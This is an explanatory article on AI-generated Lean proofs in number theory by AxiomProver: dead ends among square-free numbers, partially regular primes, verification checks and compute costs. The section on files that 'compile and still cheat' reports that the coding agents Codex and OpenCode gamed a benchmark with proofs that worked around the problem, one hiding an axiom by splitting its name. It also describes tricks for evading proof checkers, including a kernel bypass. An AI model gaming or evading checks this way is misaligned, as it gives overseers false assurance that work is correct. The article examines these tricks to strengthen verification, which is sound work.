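The Chinese remainder theorem justifies this for any finite list of primes, but the product runs over all primes. The proof therefore treats the primes up to a cut-off z exactly and shows that the larger ones have little effect. For a prime p above z, the proportion of n for which p² divides n or one of the chosen extensions is at most (|S| + 1)/p². Summed over all primes above z, this is at most a constant times 1/z. Each prime also adds a rounding error, because the numbers up to X do not divide evenly into blocks of length p². Since p² cannot divide a number smaller than itself, only primes up to about √(10X) count, and the rounding errors add up to at most a constant times √X.

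The cut-off z has to grow with X so that the part left out becomes negligible, but it has to grow slowly because the exact count uses remainders modulo the product of the squares p² for all p up to z, which must stay small compared with X. Chen and colleagues let z grow like √(log X), and their final error is at most a constant times X/√(log X).

That bound is very crude. Even if the constant were 1, the error would exceed the expected number of dead ends until X had more than 10¹⁷ digits. This doesn't affect the theorem, because a limiting proportion requires only that the error eventually become negligible compared with X. The problem given to AxiomProver required only this limiting proportion.

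For primes from 7 upwards, the factor depends only on how many non-zero digits S contains, so the formula's 1,024 terms involve just ten different infinite products. The factors for 2, 3 and 5 have to be calculated separately. Some terms are as large as 0.6 but the result is about a billionth, so the terms almost cancel and the calculation needs many decimal places.

### The calculation in base 2

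Mirsky proved the formula in 1947. It is simplest in base 2, where appending a digit to n gives 2n or 2n + 1 and there are only four sets of digits.

With no digits, the proportion is 6/π² = 0.607927.

For the digit 0, both n and 2n must be square-free, so n must be square-free and odd. The factor for the prime 2 falls from 3/4 to 1/2 and the other factors stay the same. The proportion is therefore two thirds of the previous one, or 0.405285.

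For the digit 1, both n and 2n + 1 must be square-free. Since 2n + 1 is odd, only n can be divisible by 4, so the factor for 2 is 3/4. Each odd prime p excludes two remainders modulo p², one where p² divides n and one where it divides 2n + 1. The product of 1 − 2/p² over all odd primes is about 0.645268. Multiplying this by 3/4 gives the proportion of n that meet both conditions, about 0.483951.

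For both digits together, the factor for 2 is 1/2 and the odd primes again exclude two remainders each. Half of 0.645268 is 0.322634.

The density of dead ends in base 2 is therefore

$$0.607927 - 0.405285 - 0.483951 + 0.322634 = 0.041325$$

or about one number in 24. The first two terms leave the even square-free numbers, with a proportion of 0.202642. The last two remove those for which 2n + 1 is square-free. The smallest dead end in base 2 is 22, written 10110, because 44 is a multiple of 4 and 45 is a multiple of 9.

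In base b, the random model gives a density of 0.608 · 0.392^b. The table compares this with the densities Chen and colleagues calculated from the formula.

| Base | Random model | Proved density | Model too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0935 | 0.0413 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.0366 | 0.00945 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.00563 | 0.0000816 | 69 |
| 7 | 0.000866 | 0.00000308 | 281 |
| 10 | 5.22 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.317 × 10⁻⁹ | about 40,000 |

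### Why the random model fails

In the model, each extension in base 10 has a 39 per cent chance of failing, independently of the other nine. In reality, most failures occur because the number is a multiple of 4, 9 or 25. About 36 per cent of whole numbers are multiples of at least one of these squares, and only another 3 per cent are not square-free because of a larger square.

The squares 4, 9 and 25 cannot together cover all ten digits for the same N. The square 4 covers the digits 0, 4 and 8 if N is even, and 2 and 6 if N is odd. The square 9 always covers exactly one digit, because among ten consecutive numbers only the first and last can both be multiples of 9, and N would then be a multiple of 9 too, and not square-free. The square 25 covers at most one digit. At least five digits are left, and each needs the square of a prime from 7 upwards. These squares are at least 49, so each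 can cover only one of the ten digits. A dead end therefore needs at least five different primes from 7 upwards, but only about 5 per cent of whole numbers are divisible by the square of at least one such prime.

In the most common kind of dead end, N leaves remainder 2 on division by 20, so 4 covers the digits 0, 4 and 8, and 25 covers the digit 5. In addition, 9 covers one of the digits 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. One whole number in 36 meets these conditions. If each of the remaining five digits independently had a 5 per cent chance of being covered, all five would be covered about 3 times in 10 million. But they need five different primes, which lowers the chance to about 4 in 100 million. Dividing by 36 gives a density of about 1.15 × 10⁻⁹, which is 87 per cent of the proved total. The dead end 231546210170694222 is of this kind, and the remaining five digits are covered using the five smallest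 primes available.

Chen and colleagues explain the model's failure mainly by the rule that the square of a larger prime can obstruct only one digit. In the calculation above, that rule accounts for a factor of about 8. Much more of the gap comes from the small squares, which cause most failures but can cover only half the digits.

The Chinese remainder theorem can also be used to find dead ends. One assigns a suitable square to each digit, and the theorem guarantees numbers N with all the required remainders. A positive proportion of these N are square-free. The method works in every base, so every base has dead ends.

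The error was hard to see in data on single digits. Miller and colleagues found that, for numbers up to a million, an extension of a square-free number is square-free about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for extensions of other numbers. This departure from independence is small, which explains why the model predicts average walks fairly well. But a dead end requires ten failures at once, and the dependence between digits greatly affects the probability of that.

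The theorem does not settle whether an infinite walk exists. A number whose walks all stop after 50 steps need not be a dead end, so every walk could eventually stop even though dead ends are rare.

### Bernoulli numbers and Fermat's Last Theorem

The Bernoulli numbers are the coefficients in the series

$$\frac{t}{e^t-1} = \sum_{n\ge0} B_n\,\frac{t^n}{n!}$$

In the formula for a sum of squares, 1² + 2² + … + n² = n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6, the 1/6 is B₂. After B₁, every Bernoulli number with an odd index is 0. The even ones start small and then grow very fast:

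| Index | Bernoulli number | Primes dividing the numerator |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1/6, −1/30, 1/42, −1/30 | none |
| 10 | 5/66 | 5 |
| 12 | −691/2730 | 691 |
| 14 | 7/6 | 7 |
| 16 | −3617/510 | 3617 |
| 18 | 43867/798 | 43867 |
| 20 | −174611/330 | 283 and 617 |

Their connection with Fermat's Last Theorem is indirect. Fermat's equation is x^p + y^p = z^p, and the theorem rules out solutions in non-zero whole numbers when p is an odd prime. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians factored the left-hand side with the help of a complex number ζ whose pth power is 1:

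$$x^p+y^p = (x+y)(x+\zeta y)(x+\zeta^2y)\cdots(x+\zeta^{p-1}y)$$

If numbers built from ζ always factored uniquely into primes, as whole numbers do, one could compare these factors with those of z^p and derive a contradiction. But unique factorization fails for p = 23 and every larger prime. A finite group called the class group measures how badly it fails.

Kummer found that the argument still works for regular primes, which are the primes p that do not divide the size of the class group. For p = 23 the class group has 3 elements, so 23 is regular even though unique factorization fails. For p = 37 it has 37 elements, so 37 is irregular. Kummer also proved that one can recognize regular primes from the numerators of Bernoulli numbers, without computing the class group. The prime 37 fails this test because it divides the numerator of B₃₂.

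*A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (2024) formalizes Kummer's theorem and notes that the only irregular primes up to 100 are 37, 59 and 67. K. L. Jensen proved in 1915 that there are infinitely many irregular primes. A heuristic by Carl Ludwig Siegel suggests that about 61 per cent of primes are regular. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor later proved Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent by other methods, but regularity still matters to number theorists because it gives information about class groups.

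### The theorem and the count

Partial regularity keeps only the beginning of Kummer's test, up to the index √p/(log p)^α for a fixed α above 1/2. The theorem is that, for some constant C that may depend on α and for all large X,

$$\#\{p\le X : p \text{ is not partially regular}\} \le C\,\frac{X}{(\log X)^{2\alpha}}$$

The shortened test is much easier to pass. For a prime near 10¹² and α = 1, it stops at an index of about 36,000, whereas the full test continues to p − 3. Some primes still fail, such as p = 43867 with α = 1, where the test runs up to index 19 and so includes B₁₈, whose numerator is 43867.

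The proof collects all the possible failures in one number. Let M = √X/(log X)^α, the upper end of the test for primes near X. The range of the test grows with p, apart from a few small primes that do not affect the result. A failing prime up to X must therefore divide the numerator of some Bernoulli number with index at most M. Multiply all these numerators together and call the product P. Every failing prime divides P, so it is enough to bound how many different primes can do so. For M = 20, the product is

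$$P = 5\cdot691\cdot7\cdot3617\cdot43867\cdot283\cdot617$$

so at most seven primes can fail a test that stops at B₂₀ or earlier.

To bound P in general, the proof starts with Euler's formula for the size of a Bernoulli number:

$$|B_{2k}| = \frac{2\,(2k)!}{(2\pi)^{2k}}\left(1+\frac{1}{2^{2k}}+\frac{1}{3^{2k}}+\cdots\right)$$

The sum in brackets is close to 1, and the factorial dominates, so the logarithm of |B₂ₖ| is at most a constant times k log k. The numerator is |B₂ₖ| times the denominator, which is small enough that the numerator's logarithm satisfies a bound of the same form. Adding these bounds over the whole range shows that log P is at most a constant times M² log M.

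The next step uses the fact that a number with many different prime factors has to be very large. The product of r different primes is at least 1 · 2 · 3 ⋯ r, whose logarithm is roughly r log r. Hence P has at most a constant times log P/log log P different prime factors. Since log log P is at least about log M, the two logarithms of M cancel:

$$\text{number of failing primes} \le C\,\frac{M^2\log M}{\log M} = C\,M^2 = C\,\frac{X}{(\log X)^{2\alpha}}$$

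Dividing by X/log X, the approximate number of primes up to X, bounds the share of primes that fail by a constant times (log X)^(1−2α). For α = 1/2, the exponent is 0, so the bound stays constant and does not show that failures are rare. For any α above 1/2, the exponent is negative and the share shrinks to zero as X grows, though the decline can be extremely slow. For α = 0.6, log X has to grow 32-fold for the bound to halve, which means raising X to the 32nd power.

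The cancellation of log M is essential. If the proof used only the fact that every prime is at least 2, it would bound the number of primes dividing P by a constant times M² log M, and the result would hold only for α above 1.

The true number of failures is probably far smaller than the theorem allows. If a prime p divided each numerator with probability 1/p, it would fail its test with probability below 1/(2√p), and there would be fewer than about √X/log X failures up to X. Dead ends are a reason not to trust such models too far, but the gap between √X and the theorem's bound of nearly X is large enough to suggest that the method gives a much weaker bound than the truth.

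### The length of the Lean proof

AxiomProver's solution file has about 3,500 lines. More than 1,000 of them prove a consequence of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem about the denominators of Bernoulli numbers, which the human text cites without proof. According to that theorem, the denominator of B₂ₖ is the product of all primes q for which q − 1 divides 2k. For B₁₂ these primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, so the denominator is 2730.

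An upper bound on the denominators is enough, as in AxiomProver's extra run, and one follows from the standard rule for calculating each Bernoulli number from the earlier ones:

$$(n+1)B_n = -\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{j}B_j$$

Induction from B₀ = 1 shows that the denominator of Bₙ always divides (n + 1)!. This bound is far larger than the actual denominators, but its logarithm is at most a constant times n log n, which is all the proof requires. A person who noticed this could have avoided most of those 1,000 lines, so the length of the file is a poor guide to the difficulty of the theorem.

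Taking the Bernoulli numbers one at a time also shortens the counting argument. The factorial bound on the denominator makes the numerator of B₂ₖ less than (2k)^(4k). A prime whose shortened test reaches B₂ₖ is larger than (2k)², so fewer than 2k such primes can divide the numerator. Summing 2k over the indices 2k up to M gives about M²/4, so any constant above 1/4 works in the theorem for large X. AxiomProver found a constant of 10 in an extra run.

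Axiom Math lists the prime number theorem among the standard tools that AxiomProver had to use, but the bound on the number of failing primes doesn't depend on it. Going from that bound to "almost all primes" requires only that the number of primes up to X is at least a constant times X/log X, which Chebyshev proved decades before the prime number theorem was proved.

### The corollaries on class groups

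Number theorists will probably care most about the corollaries, which are not part of the Lean proof and rest on published theorems. The main corollaries concern the part of the class group whose size is a power of p. The symmetries of the number system built from ζ split this part into p − 1 pieces called eigenspaces, half of them even and half odd.

Jacques Herbrand proved in 1932 that if p does not divide the numerator of B₂ₖ, a corresponding odd piece is zero. Ken Ribet proved the converse in 1976. The corollaries on class groups need only Herbrand's direction, which implies that for a partially regular prime, all the odd pieces in the tested range are zero. Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt's reflection theorem shows that each even piece is zero if its odd partner is, so the even partners of these pieces are also zero.

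The result is a partial version of the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture, according to which every even piece is zero for every odd prime. William Hart, David Harvey and Wilson Ong have verified the conjecture by computer for all primes below 2³¹, about two billion. The corollary covers almost all primes of any size but only a small part of the class group. For a prime near 10¹² and α = 1, it applies to about 18,000 of the roughly 500 billion even pieces. *Density of Vanishing of Certain Eigenspaces of Cyclotomic Class Groups* (2026), a later paper on how often such pieces vanish, cites the partial regularity theorem.

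Other corollaries concern p-adic L-functions, algebraic K-groups and congruences between modular forms. Ramanujan found the best-known of these congruences. For every n, his tau function τ(n) and the sum of the 11th powers of the divisors of n differ by a multiple of 691, the prime in the numerator of B₁₂. When n = 2, the two values are −24 and 2,049, which differ by 2,073 = 3 · 691. Ramanujan's example has weight 12. A partially regular prime cannot produce a congruence of this kind at any weight within its tested range.

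## How the Lean files were checked and what the checks guarantee

The solution file for the Chen–Gendron lemma is 149 lines long, and the one for partially regular primes has about 3,500. A reader doesn't have to follow every line if software confirms that the file compiles in the declared version of Lean, contains no `sorry`, depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and proves the theorem in the problem file without changing any definitions. People still have to judge whether that theorem is the one the mathematicians meant, which is important here because AxiomProver also wrote the problem file.

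### The four checks

All four February papers specify Lean 4.26.0. The exact version matters because Lean and Mathlib change quickly. In February, the person who runs wal.sh tried to rebuild the Chen–Gendron files with a pre-release of Lean 4.27.0. The build failed because a change in how Lean handles text had broken one of Mathlib's tools. It succeeded with Lean 4.26.0 on a Linux machine in the cloud.

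A successful build is weak evidence by itself. The log of that build also has a tick next to the problem file, whose only proof is a `sorry`.

One command covers both `sorry` and the axioms:

```lean
#print axioms main_theorem
```

Lean then prints every axiom the theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. The Lean reference manual recommends this check because the editor can show check marks next to a theorem even when something it depends on is unfinished. Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, so a gap anywhere in the proof appears in the list.

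For the Chen–Gendron lemma, Chen and colleagues found only the axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which all support ordinary mathematical reasoning. `propext` lets a tactic replace a statement inside a larger formula with an equivalent one, such as "x is at least 5" with "x is greater than 4" when x is a whole number. Mathlib builds finite sets from lists, and `Quot.sound` makes two lists with the same members in a different order count as the same collection. Lean uses `Classical.choice` to derive the principle that every statement is either true or false, which many proofs by contradiction need.

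The list also shows whether a proof relies on a computer calculation that the kernel never checked. The tactic `native_decide` compiles and runs a program and accepts its answer. This requires an extra axiom, so a proof that depends only on the standard three can't have used `native_decide`.

The last check compares the solution file with the problem file. It has to cover the definitions as well as the text of the theorem, because the theorem's meaning depends on them. For example, the Chen–Gendron lemma is an equation between two functions that both files define. If the solution file defined both functions as 0, the text of the theorem would be the same, but it would mean only that 0 = 0 − 0.

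### How a file can compile and still cheat

Lean lets users define new commands, notation and tactics, which gives an author many ways to hide that a file doesn't prove what it appears to prove. A model can learn these tricks without malicious intent if the checker used in its training doesn't catch them.

Xin and colleagues give an example in which a file defines a new command, `totally_safe_decl`, that secretly declares a false statement as an axiom. A custom tactic, `fake_simp`, then uses the axiom to prove that 1 = 2. The coding agents Codex and OpenCode did something similar on FormalQualBench, a benchmark from the company Math Inc, where both submitted solutions that compiled but worked around the problem. One submission built the word "axiom" by joining "ax" and "iom", so a search for the word would have found nothing. The axiom check still catches this because Lean lists the axiom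 however the file created it.

In another of their examples, a file defines a function called `sqrt` that returns its input unchanged, and then proves `sqrt 4 = 4`. There is no suspicious axiom this time, so a tool has to detect that this `sqrt` is not Mathlib's.

The most serious trick bypasses the kernel. Normally the kernel checks every theorem before Lean stores it, but Lean's programming interface also lets a file store a theorem without this check. A file could store a "proof" of a contradiction this way and derive anything from it, and the axiom list would still look normal. To detect the trick, a tool has to run everything the file stored through the kernel again, a process called replay.

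AXLE's `verify_proof` rejects a proof that contains `sorry`, uses extra axioms, changes the statement or its definitions, or uses code marked `unsafe`. It does not replay the proof through the kernel to confirm that the kernel has checked everything. According to the tool's documentation page, Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the company does not expect to fix this known limitation, and people checking untrusted code should consider using another tool as well.

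SafeVerify, by a developer who uses the name GasStationManager, replays the submitted file. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists its limitations. For example, SafeVerify doesn't replay the libraries that the file imports, and it doesn't protect against code that tampers with other files during compilation.

Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. It builds the problem and solution files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer. It then compares every definition that the theorem's statement relies on, checks the axioms and replays the solution. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, users can add a second kernel, called nanoda, so that a fault in one kernel is not enough to let a false theorem through. One condition of the guarantee is that users have not compiled the solution file beforehand, because its code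 could have altered the problem file.

Stricter checks take longer. When Xin and colleagues ran all three tools on 1,000 requests from AXLE's normal traffic, the median time was about 1 second for `verify_proof`, 10 seconds for SafeVerify and 96 seconds for Comparator. Comparator reached a verdict on 938 requests, and its verdict matched that of `verify_proof` every time. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that `verify_proof` accepted, but only because of how Lean names private lemmas.

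This offers limited reassurance, because the danger is a tool that accepts a bad proof, and both tools rejected the proof in 880 of the 938 cases. Finding no errors among the 58 acceptances is still compatible with an error rate of about 5 per cent. These requests were also not attempts to fool the checker.

A kernel bypass is very unlikely in the proof of the Chen–Gendron lemma. It would need code that manipulates Lean itself, which would stand out in a file of 149 lines, and the lemmas that wal.sh lists from the file are ordinary facts about division and sums. Such code would be easier to miss in a file of 3,500 lines, so a replay would be more useful there.

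Replaying a proof with one kernel still relies on that kernel being correct. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, runs them on both valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept. There is no sign that any of the February proofs depends on a kernel fault, and checking them with nanoda as a second kernel would make that less likely.

### Who checked which result

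The public record is uneven. The table includes the Putnam solutions for comparison.

| Result | Checks that Axiom describes | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron lemma | All four, with AXLE | wal.sh compiled the files |
| Fel's conjecture | Verified in Lean 4.26.0; AXLE used in the work | Two Lean users worked out which imports the proof needs |
| Partially regular primes | Verified in Lean 4.26.0; AXLE used in the work | None known |
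| Dead ends | Verified in Lean 4.26.0 | None known |
| Putnam 2025 | SafeVerify | None known |

Only the paper on the Chen–Gendron conjecture lists the axioms and names the tool. The papers on Fel's conjecture and partially regular primes state that their authors verified the proofs in Lean 4.26.0, but give no details. Schneidman and colleagues write that AXLE helped with both results, but do not specify which of its 14 tools Axiom used on the final files. Axiom very likely ran `verify_proof`, which it built for this purpose, but it has not published the results of such a check for these two proofs.

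Zhao noted that Axiom claimed in its repository to have verified the Putnam solutions with SafeVerify, a third-party tool. Comparator was still new then. In late December, Rute (2025) called it "at best, a beta version" in *Does anyone use Comparator?* but urged people to try it. Axiom later offered a hosted version. According to an early documentation page, Axiom Math's *comparator*, it worked only with Lean 4.21.0, so it could not have handled the February files.

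Axiom has since made independent checking easier by giving a Comparator command for each of the six conjectures in its repository on partition polynomials. Reservoir's *On the paucity of lattice triangles* has similar instructions for another of the company's results. The page for the dead-end files has no such instructions, although a reader could write the short configuration file that Comparator needs.

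No outsider seems to have published a full check of any of the four February proofs, including the axioms used and a comparison of the two files. Axiom owns AXLE, but this matters only slightly because the files are public and others could easily repeat the check and expose a false report.

The guarantee AXLE provides when it accepts a proof depends on the settings. A user can tell `verify_proof` to allow `sorry` in particular lemmas or to accept extra axioms, and Axiom Math's *Axiom Lean Engine* announced further options for more permissive use in October 2026. A report of an AXLE check should therefore include the settings or, as Chen and colleagues did, the list of axioms.

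### Reading the Lean statement of Lemma 2.5

The July revision of the Chen–Gendron paper prints the formal statement and explains it. The statement begins with two definitions. `countingFunctionN k n` stands for N_k(n), the number of pairs in the conjecture. Here are its parts, with p for a pair, `p.1` for b₁ and `p.2` for b₂:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `let m := (k - 1) / 2` | m is half of k − 1 |
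| `Finset.Icc 1 m ×ˢ Finset.Icc 1 m` | Take all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to m |
| `m + 1 ≤ p.1 + p.2` | The sum is at least m + 1 |
| `p.2 % k = (n * p.1) % k` | b₂ and n·b₁ leave the same remainder on division by k |
| `Finset.filter` | Keep the pairs that meet both conditions |
| `Finset.card` | Count them |

Since m + 1 equals (k + 1)/2, these are exactly the conditions in the conjecture. The definition of m uses subtraction and division on natural numbers, but both are exact here because k is odd and at least 3, so k − 1 is positive and even.

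The other definition, `floorSumF k a`, stands for F_k(a). It uses the same m and then adds up the terms:

```lean
∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 m, (a * i + m) / k
```

The printed formula rounds each fraction down. The Lean code does the same without a rounding symbol, because Lean's division on natural numbers already rounds down. For k = 7 and a = 2, the fractions are 5/7, 7/7 and 9/7, which Lean evaluates as 0, 1 and 1. The total is the correct 2, rather than the 3 that unrounded fractions would give.

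The theorem assumes that k is at least 3 and odd, and that n and n + 1 are both coprime to k. Its conclusion is:

```lean
(countingFunctionN k n : ℤ) =
  (floorSumF k (n + 1) : ℤ) - (floorSumF k n : ℤ)
```

The symbol ℤ stands for the integers. Lean converts each sum to an integer before subtracting, so a negative difference would stay negative. If it subtracted first, a negative difference would become 0. Here the result is the same either way, because F_k(a) never decreases as a increases, but with the conversion the reader doesn't have to work that out.

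The names of the two unused coprimality assumptions begin with an underscore in the solution file but not in the copy of the problem file on wal.sh. The statements still match, because Lean ignores the names of assumptions when it compares two statements. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the theorem is true but applies to no cases, and it can be proved from the contradiction alone. Because this proof never uses the two coprimality assumptions, it can't depend on a contradiction that involves them.

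The Lean theorem is slightly narrower than the printed lemma in two ways. First, it assumes that both n and n + 1 are coprime to k, while the lemma assumes this only of n. The proof works without either assumption. Second, the Lean theorem doesn't cover negative n, because it takes n to be a natural number, while the lemma allows any integer. The result extends easily to negative n, because adding k to n changes neither side of the equation. For example, when k = 7, n = −2 and n = 5 both give a count of 2.

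A reader can also test the definitions by having Lean evaluate `countingFunctionN 7 n` for n from 1 to 5, which should give 2, 0, 2, 0, 2. This helps catch misunderstandings about rounding or the ends of a range.

The Lean theorem matches Lemma 2.5, except that it adds an assumption about n + 1 and omits negative values of n. The paper goes too far in describing the lemma as equivalent to the number-theoretic content of the conjecture, because the Lean theorem includes nothing about parity.

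### When the same system writes the statement and the proof

Comparator's guarantee depends on the problem file being trustworthy. This is a reasonable assumption in a competition, where the organisers write the problems and the contestants write the solutions. In the February runs, however, AxiomProver wrote both files. A successful comparison therefore shows only that the system proved the theorem it had written down, and someone still has to read that theorem to check that it states the intended result.

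Mistakes in translation are most dangerous when they make a theorem easier to prove. If a mistake instead makes the theorem false, the system will fail to prove it, and people will probably notice that something is wrong. For example, a Lean version of Fel's conjecture with the paper's misprinted sign would have had no proof.

The theorem on partially regular primes shows how small such a mistake can be. In simplified notation, the first line below is the theorem and the second is a worthless imitation:

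```lean
∃ C, ∀ X ≥ 3, failures X ≤ C * bound X
∀ X ≥ 3, ∃ C, failures X ≤ C * bound X
```

The first line requires one constant C that works for every X, but the second allows a different C for each X, which makes it trivially true because one can always choose a large enough C. Both lines compile, and a proof of the second could pass all four checks. There is no evidence that AxiomProver made this mistake, but the paper does not print the Lean statement, so readers have to open the problem file to rule it out.

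Fel's conjecture needs more care because its statement depends on a longer chain of definitions, from the gaps and the numerator to the polynomials T_n and the numbers K_p. Chen and colleagues do not print the Lean versions of these definitions.

The Google DeepMind system described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) instead starts from a Lean statement in a public collection of conjectures. Comments in the file mark where the system can add lemmas. This makes it harder for the system to change the question, although the people who wrote the statement may have made mistakes.

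Anthropic describes a large project, building on earlier Lean work on Fermat's Last Theorem, in which Claude agents wrote statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. Such checks can catch careless errors, but agents based on the same model may share misunderstandings. This hardly matters for intermediate lemmas, because a badly stated lemma either helps to prove the main theorem or wastes time. A person still needs to read the final statement and its definitions.

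Nobody seems to have reported an unfaithful statement in any of the four February results. That is mildly encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if there were a record of who had read the problem files.

### Formulas that only restate the question

A problem that asks for an answer creates a further difficulty. The usual way to set one in Lean is to leave a gap in a definition, which the solver fills in along with the proof. Reservoir illustrates how this can go wrong with a challenge to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true:

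```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as `RiemannHypothesis` and then prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Lean accepts this, and so does Comparator, whose developers say that someone or something else must always check the answer. Axiom's `verify_proof` does not check the form of an answer either. Axiom Math says it is unclear what should count as a "closed-form solution", and that this may be a philosophical question.

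The dead-end problem is of this type, and the repository's description confirms that the problem file includes AxiomProver's formula. Comparing the two files therefore doesn't test the answer, because both files already contain that formula.

The formula that Chen and colleagues print in ordinary notation is a real answer because it isn't stated in terms of dead ends or their limiting proportion. The number of excluded remainders, ν_p(S), is defined by a count, but that count is finite and easy to carry out for each prime.

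The paper does not print the formula in Lean, so a reader would need to check the problem file to confirm that it has the same components. Mathlib gives an infinite product the value 1 if it does not converge. This does no harm here because the products converge, and if one of them had the wrong value, the theorem would give the wrong density and could not be proved.

Readers can check the printed answer without Lean in two ways. They can count the dead ends in base 2 up to a million and compare the total with the formula's prediction of about 41,300. They can also compare the answer with Mirsky's proof of the same result from 1947. Of the four February results, the dead-end theorem has the least detailed record of formal checks, but it is the only one with an earlier human proof.

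## Time and computing power used

Axiom does not appear to have published a running time, token count or cost for any of the four February proofs. Chen and colleagues do not describe the hardware in the papers.

Axiom Math's later announcements give durations only for projects in which people worked alongside AxiomProver, so they don't show how long it needs to find a proof by itself. The company attributes one October result, about polynomials in three variables, to "weeks of human–AI collaboration", and the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups took 24 days.

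### Overnight, or in about a day

The only timing available for an individual February problem is for the Chen–Gendron conjecture. Dawei Chen told Ken Ono about it at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in January 2026, and WIRED reported that Ono showed Chen a proof the next morning.

This was probably the output of the discovery phase, not a Lean proof of the whole conjecture, since the published Lean files cover only Lemma 2.5. AxiomProver may have proved the lemma in Lean the same night or on a later day. Lean users had found the paper online by 7 February, so everything, including writing the paper, took at most about five weeks.

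The computing power used also can't be calculated from a running time of one night, because the number of agents is unknown. A hundred agents working for ten hours do about as much computing as one agent working for six weeks.

In May, Ono gave a more general figure, reported in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*. In some cases, he said, AxiomProver had gone from an open research problem to a complete, machine-checked proof in roughly 24 hours. He did not identify the problems. The Chen–Gendron proof does not fit this description because it was only partly checked. The other three February results might, but Axiom had more papers by May, so he may have meant later ones. The figure covers only some cases, and other runs may have taken much longer or failed.

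### The Putnam runs

The best measurements come from the Putnam exam of December 2025, two months before the four papers. Axiom Math published the minutes and tokens used for every problem, along with the length of the proof. The last column of the table shows the number of tokens used per line of Lean in the finished proof.

| Problem | Solved during the exam | Minutes | Tokens | Lines of Lean | Tokens per line |
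|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | 110 | 7 million | 652 | 11,000 |
| A2 | Yes | 185 | 6 million | 556 | 11,000 |
| A3 | Yes | 165 | 8 million | 1,333 | 6,000 |
| A4 | Yes | 107 | 8 million | 960 | 8,000 |
| A5 | No | 518 | 9.1 million | 2,054 | 4,000 |
| A6 | No | 259 | 16 million | 588 | 27,000 |
| B1 | Yes | 270 | 7 million | 1,386 | 5,000 |
| B2 | Yes | 65 | 2 million | 417 | 5,000 |
| B3 | Yes | 43 | 2.9 million | 340 | 9,000 |
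| B4 | No | 112 | 249,000 | 1,061 | 200 |
| B5 | Yes | 354 | 18 million | 1,495 | 12,000 |
| B6 | No | 494 | 21 million | 1,019 | 21,000 |

In total, the 12 proofs took nearly 45 hours and about 105 million tokens, and came to almost 12,000 lines.

Problems A5 and A6 were slow for different reasons. A5 asks which patterns of rises and falls are most common among the orderings of the numbers 1 to n. Axiom Math reports that its mathematicians and AxiomProver had the same natural idea of cutting each ordering at its largest or smallest number and treating the two pieces separately. People can explain this in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean version has to handle every special case and is the longest of the 12 proofs. Almost no one at the company could solve A6, a question about the powers of 2 that divide certain terms of a sequence. AxiomProver's solution is fairly short, but AxiomProver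 used more tokens per line on it than on any other, presumably mostly on attempts that don't appear in the finished file.

Axiom did not define "minutes" or "tokens", and the listed minutes may not be elapsed time. The Putnam has two three-hour sessions, and Axiom received each session's problems only after that session had begun. AxiomProver solved B1 and B5, both from the second session, before the exam ended, but their listed times are 270 and 354 minutes, both longer than the session. The minutes may therefore add up the time of several processes running at once, or they may come from later runs. If they are sums, A5, listed at 518 minutes, could have taken much less time to solve.

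The token count for B4 is also strange, because it works out to only about 2,200 tokens a minute, compared with between about 18,000 and 75,000 for the other 11 problems. The cause could be a typing error or a different way of counting. Axiom's two accounts of A6 also differ slightly. The January announcement gives five hours and the second-highest token count, while the repository gives 259 minutes and the third-highest.

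Even an accurate token count is hard to convert into money. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that searches for Lean proofs with an open-weight model. Such a model usually has to process the whole conversation so far before each new attempt. Over a long run on Eureka, the conversation grows about tenfold, but the cost of each turn only triples, because text the model has already processed is cheap to reuse. So 7 million tokens of mostly repeated text would cost far less than 7 million tokens of new writing, and Axiom's count could be either, or a mixture. On Eureka, the model takes up 86 per cent of the running time, and checking proofs in Lean takes up 9 per cent.

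The Putnam figures give only a rough estimate of how long the February runs took. The Putnam proofs took between about 0.1 and 0.5 minutes per line. At those rates, the 3,500 lines on partially regular primes would have taken between 6 and 28 hours, and the 149 lines for the Chen–Gendron lemma between about 15 minutes and just over an hour. The first range includes Ono's 24 hours, but it is so wide that this is weak support for the estimate.

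A search for a proof of an open conjecture could go on indefinitely, because the conjecture may be false or its proof may need ideas that nobody has had. The organisers of the Putnam exam, by contrast, know that every problem has a solution, and they choose problems that a very good student could solve within a session. Axiom was also still developing the system between December and February.

### Google DeepMind's search of 353 problems

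A much larger experiment by Google DeepMind gives an idea of what such searches cost. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* describes how the company ran a single system on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. These were all the catalogue's problems that had a Lean version in a public collection at the time.

The system works in episodes. In each episode, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasons about the problem and edits a Lean file, and Lean reports any errors. The model can send unproved steps to AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier prover, which tries to prove or disprove them. A cheaper model compares and ranks the unfinished proofs, and the system uses the rankings to choose which to develop further.

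One problem concerns sums of two numbers, the first with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only those digits in base 4. In the published example, AlphaProof filled three of the four gaps in ten minutes but failed on the one with the main difficulty. The model then split this gap into smaller lemmas, and after a few more edits AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

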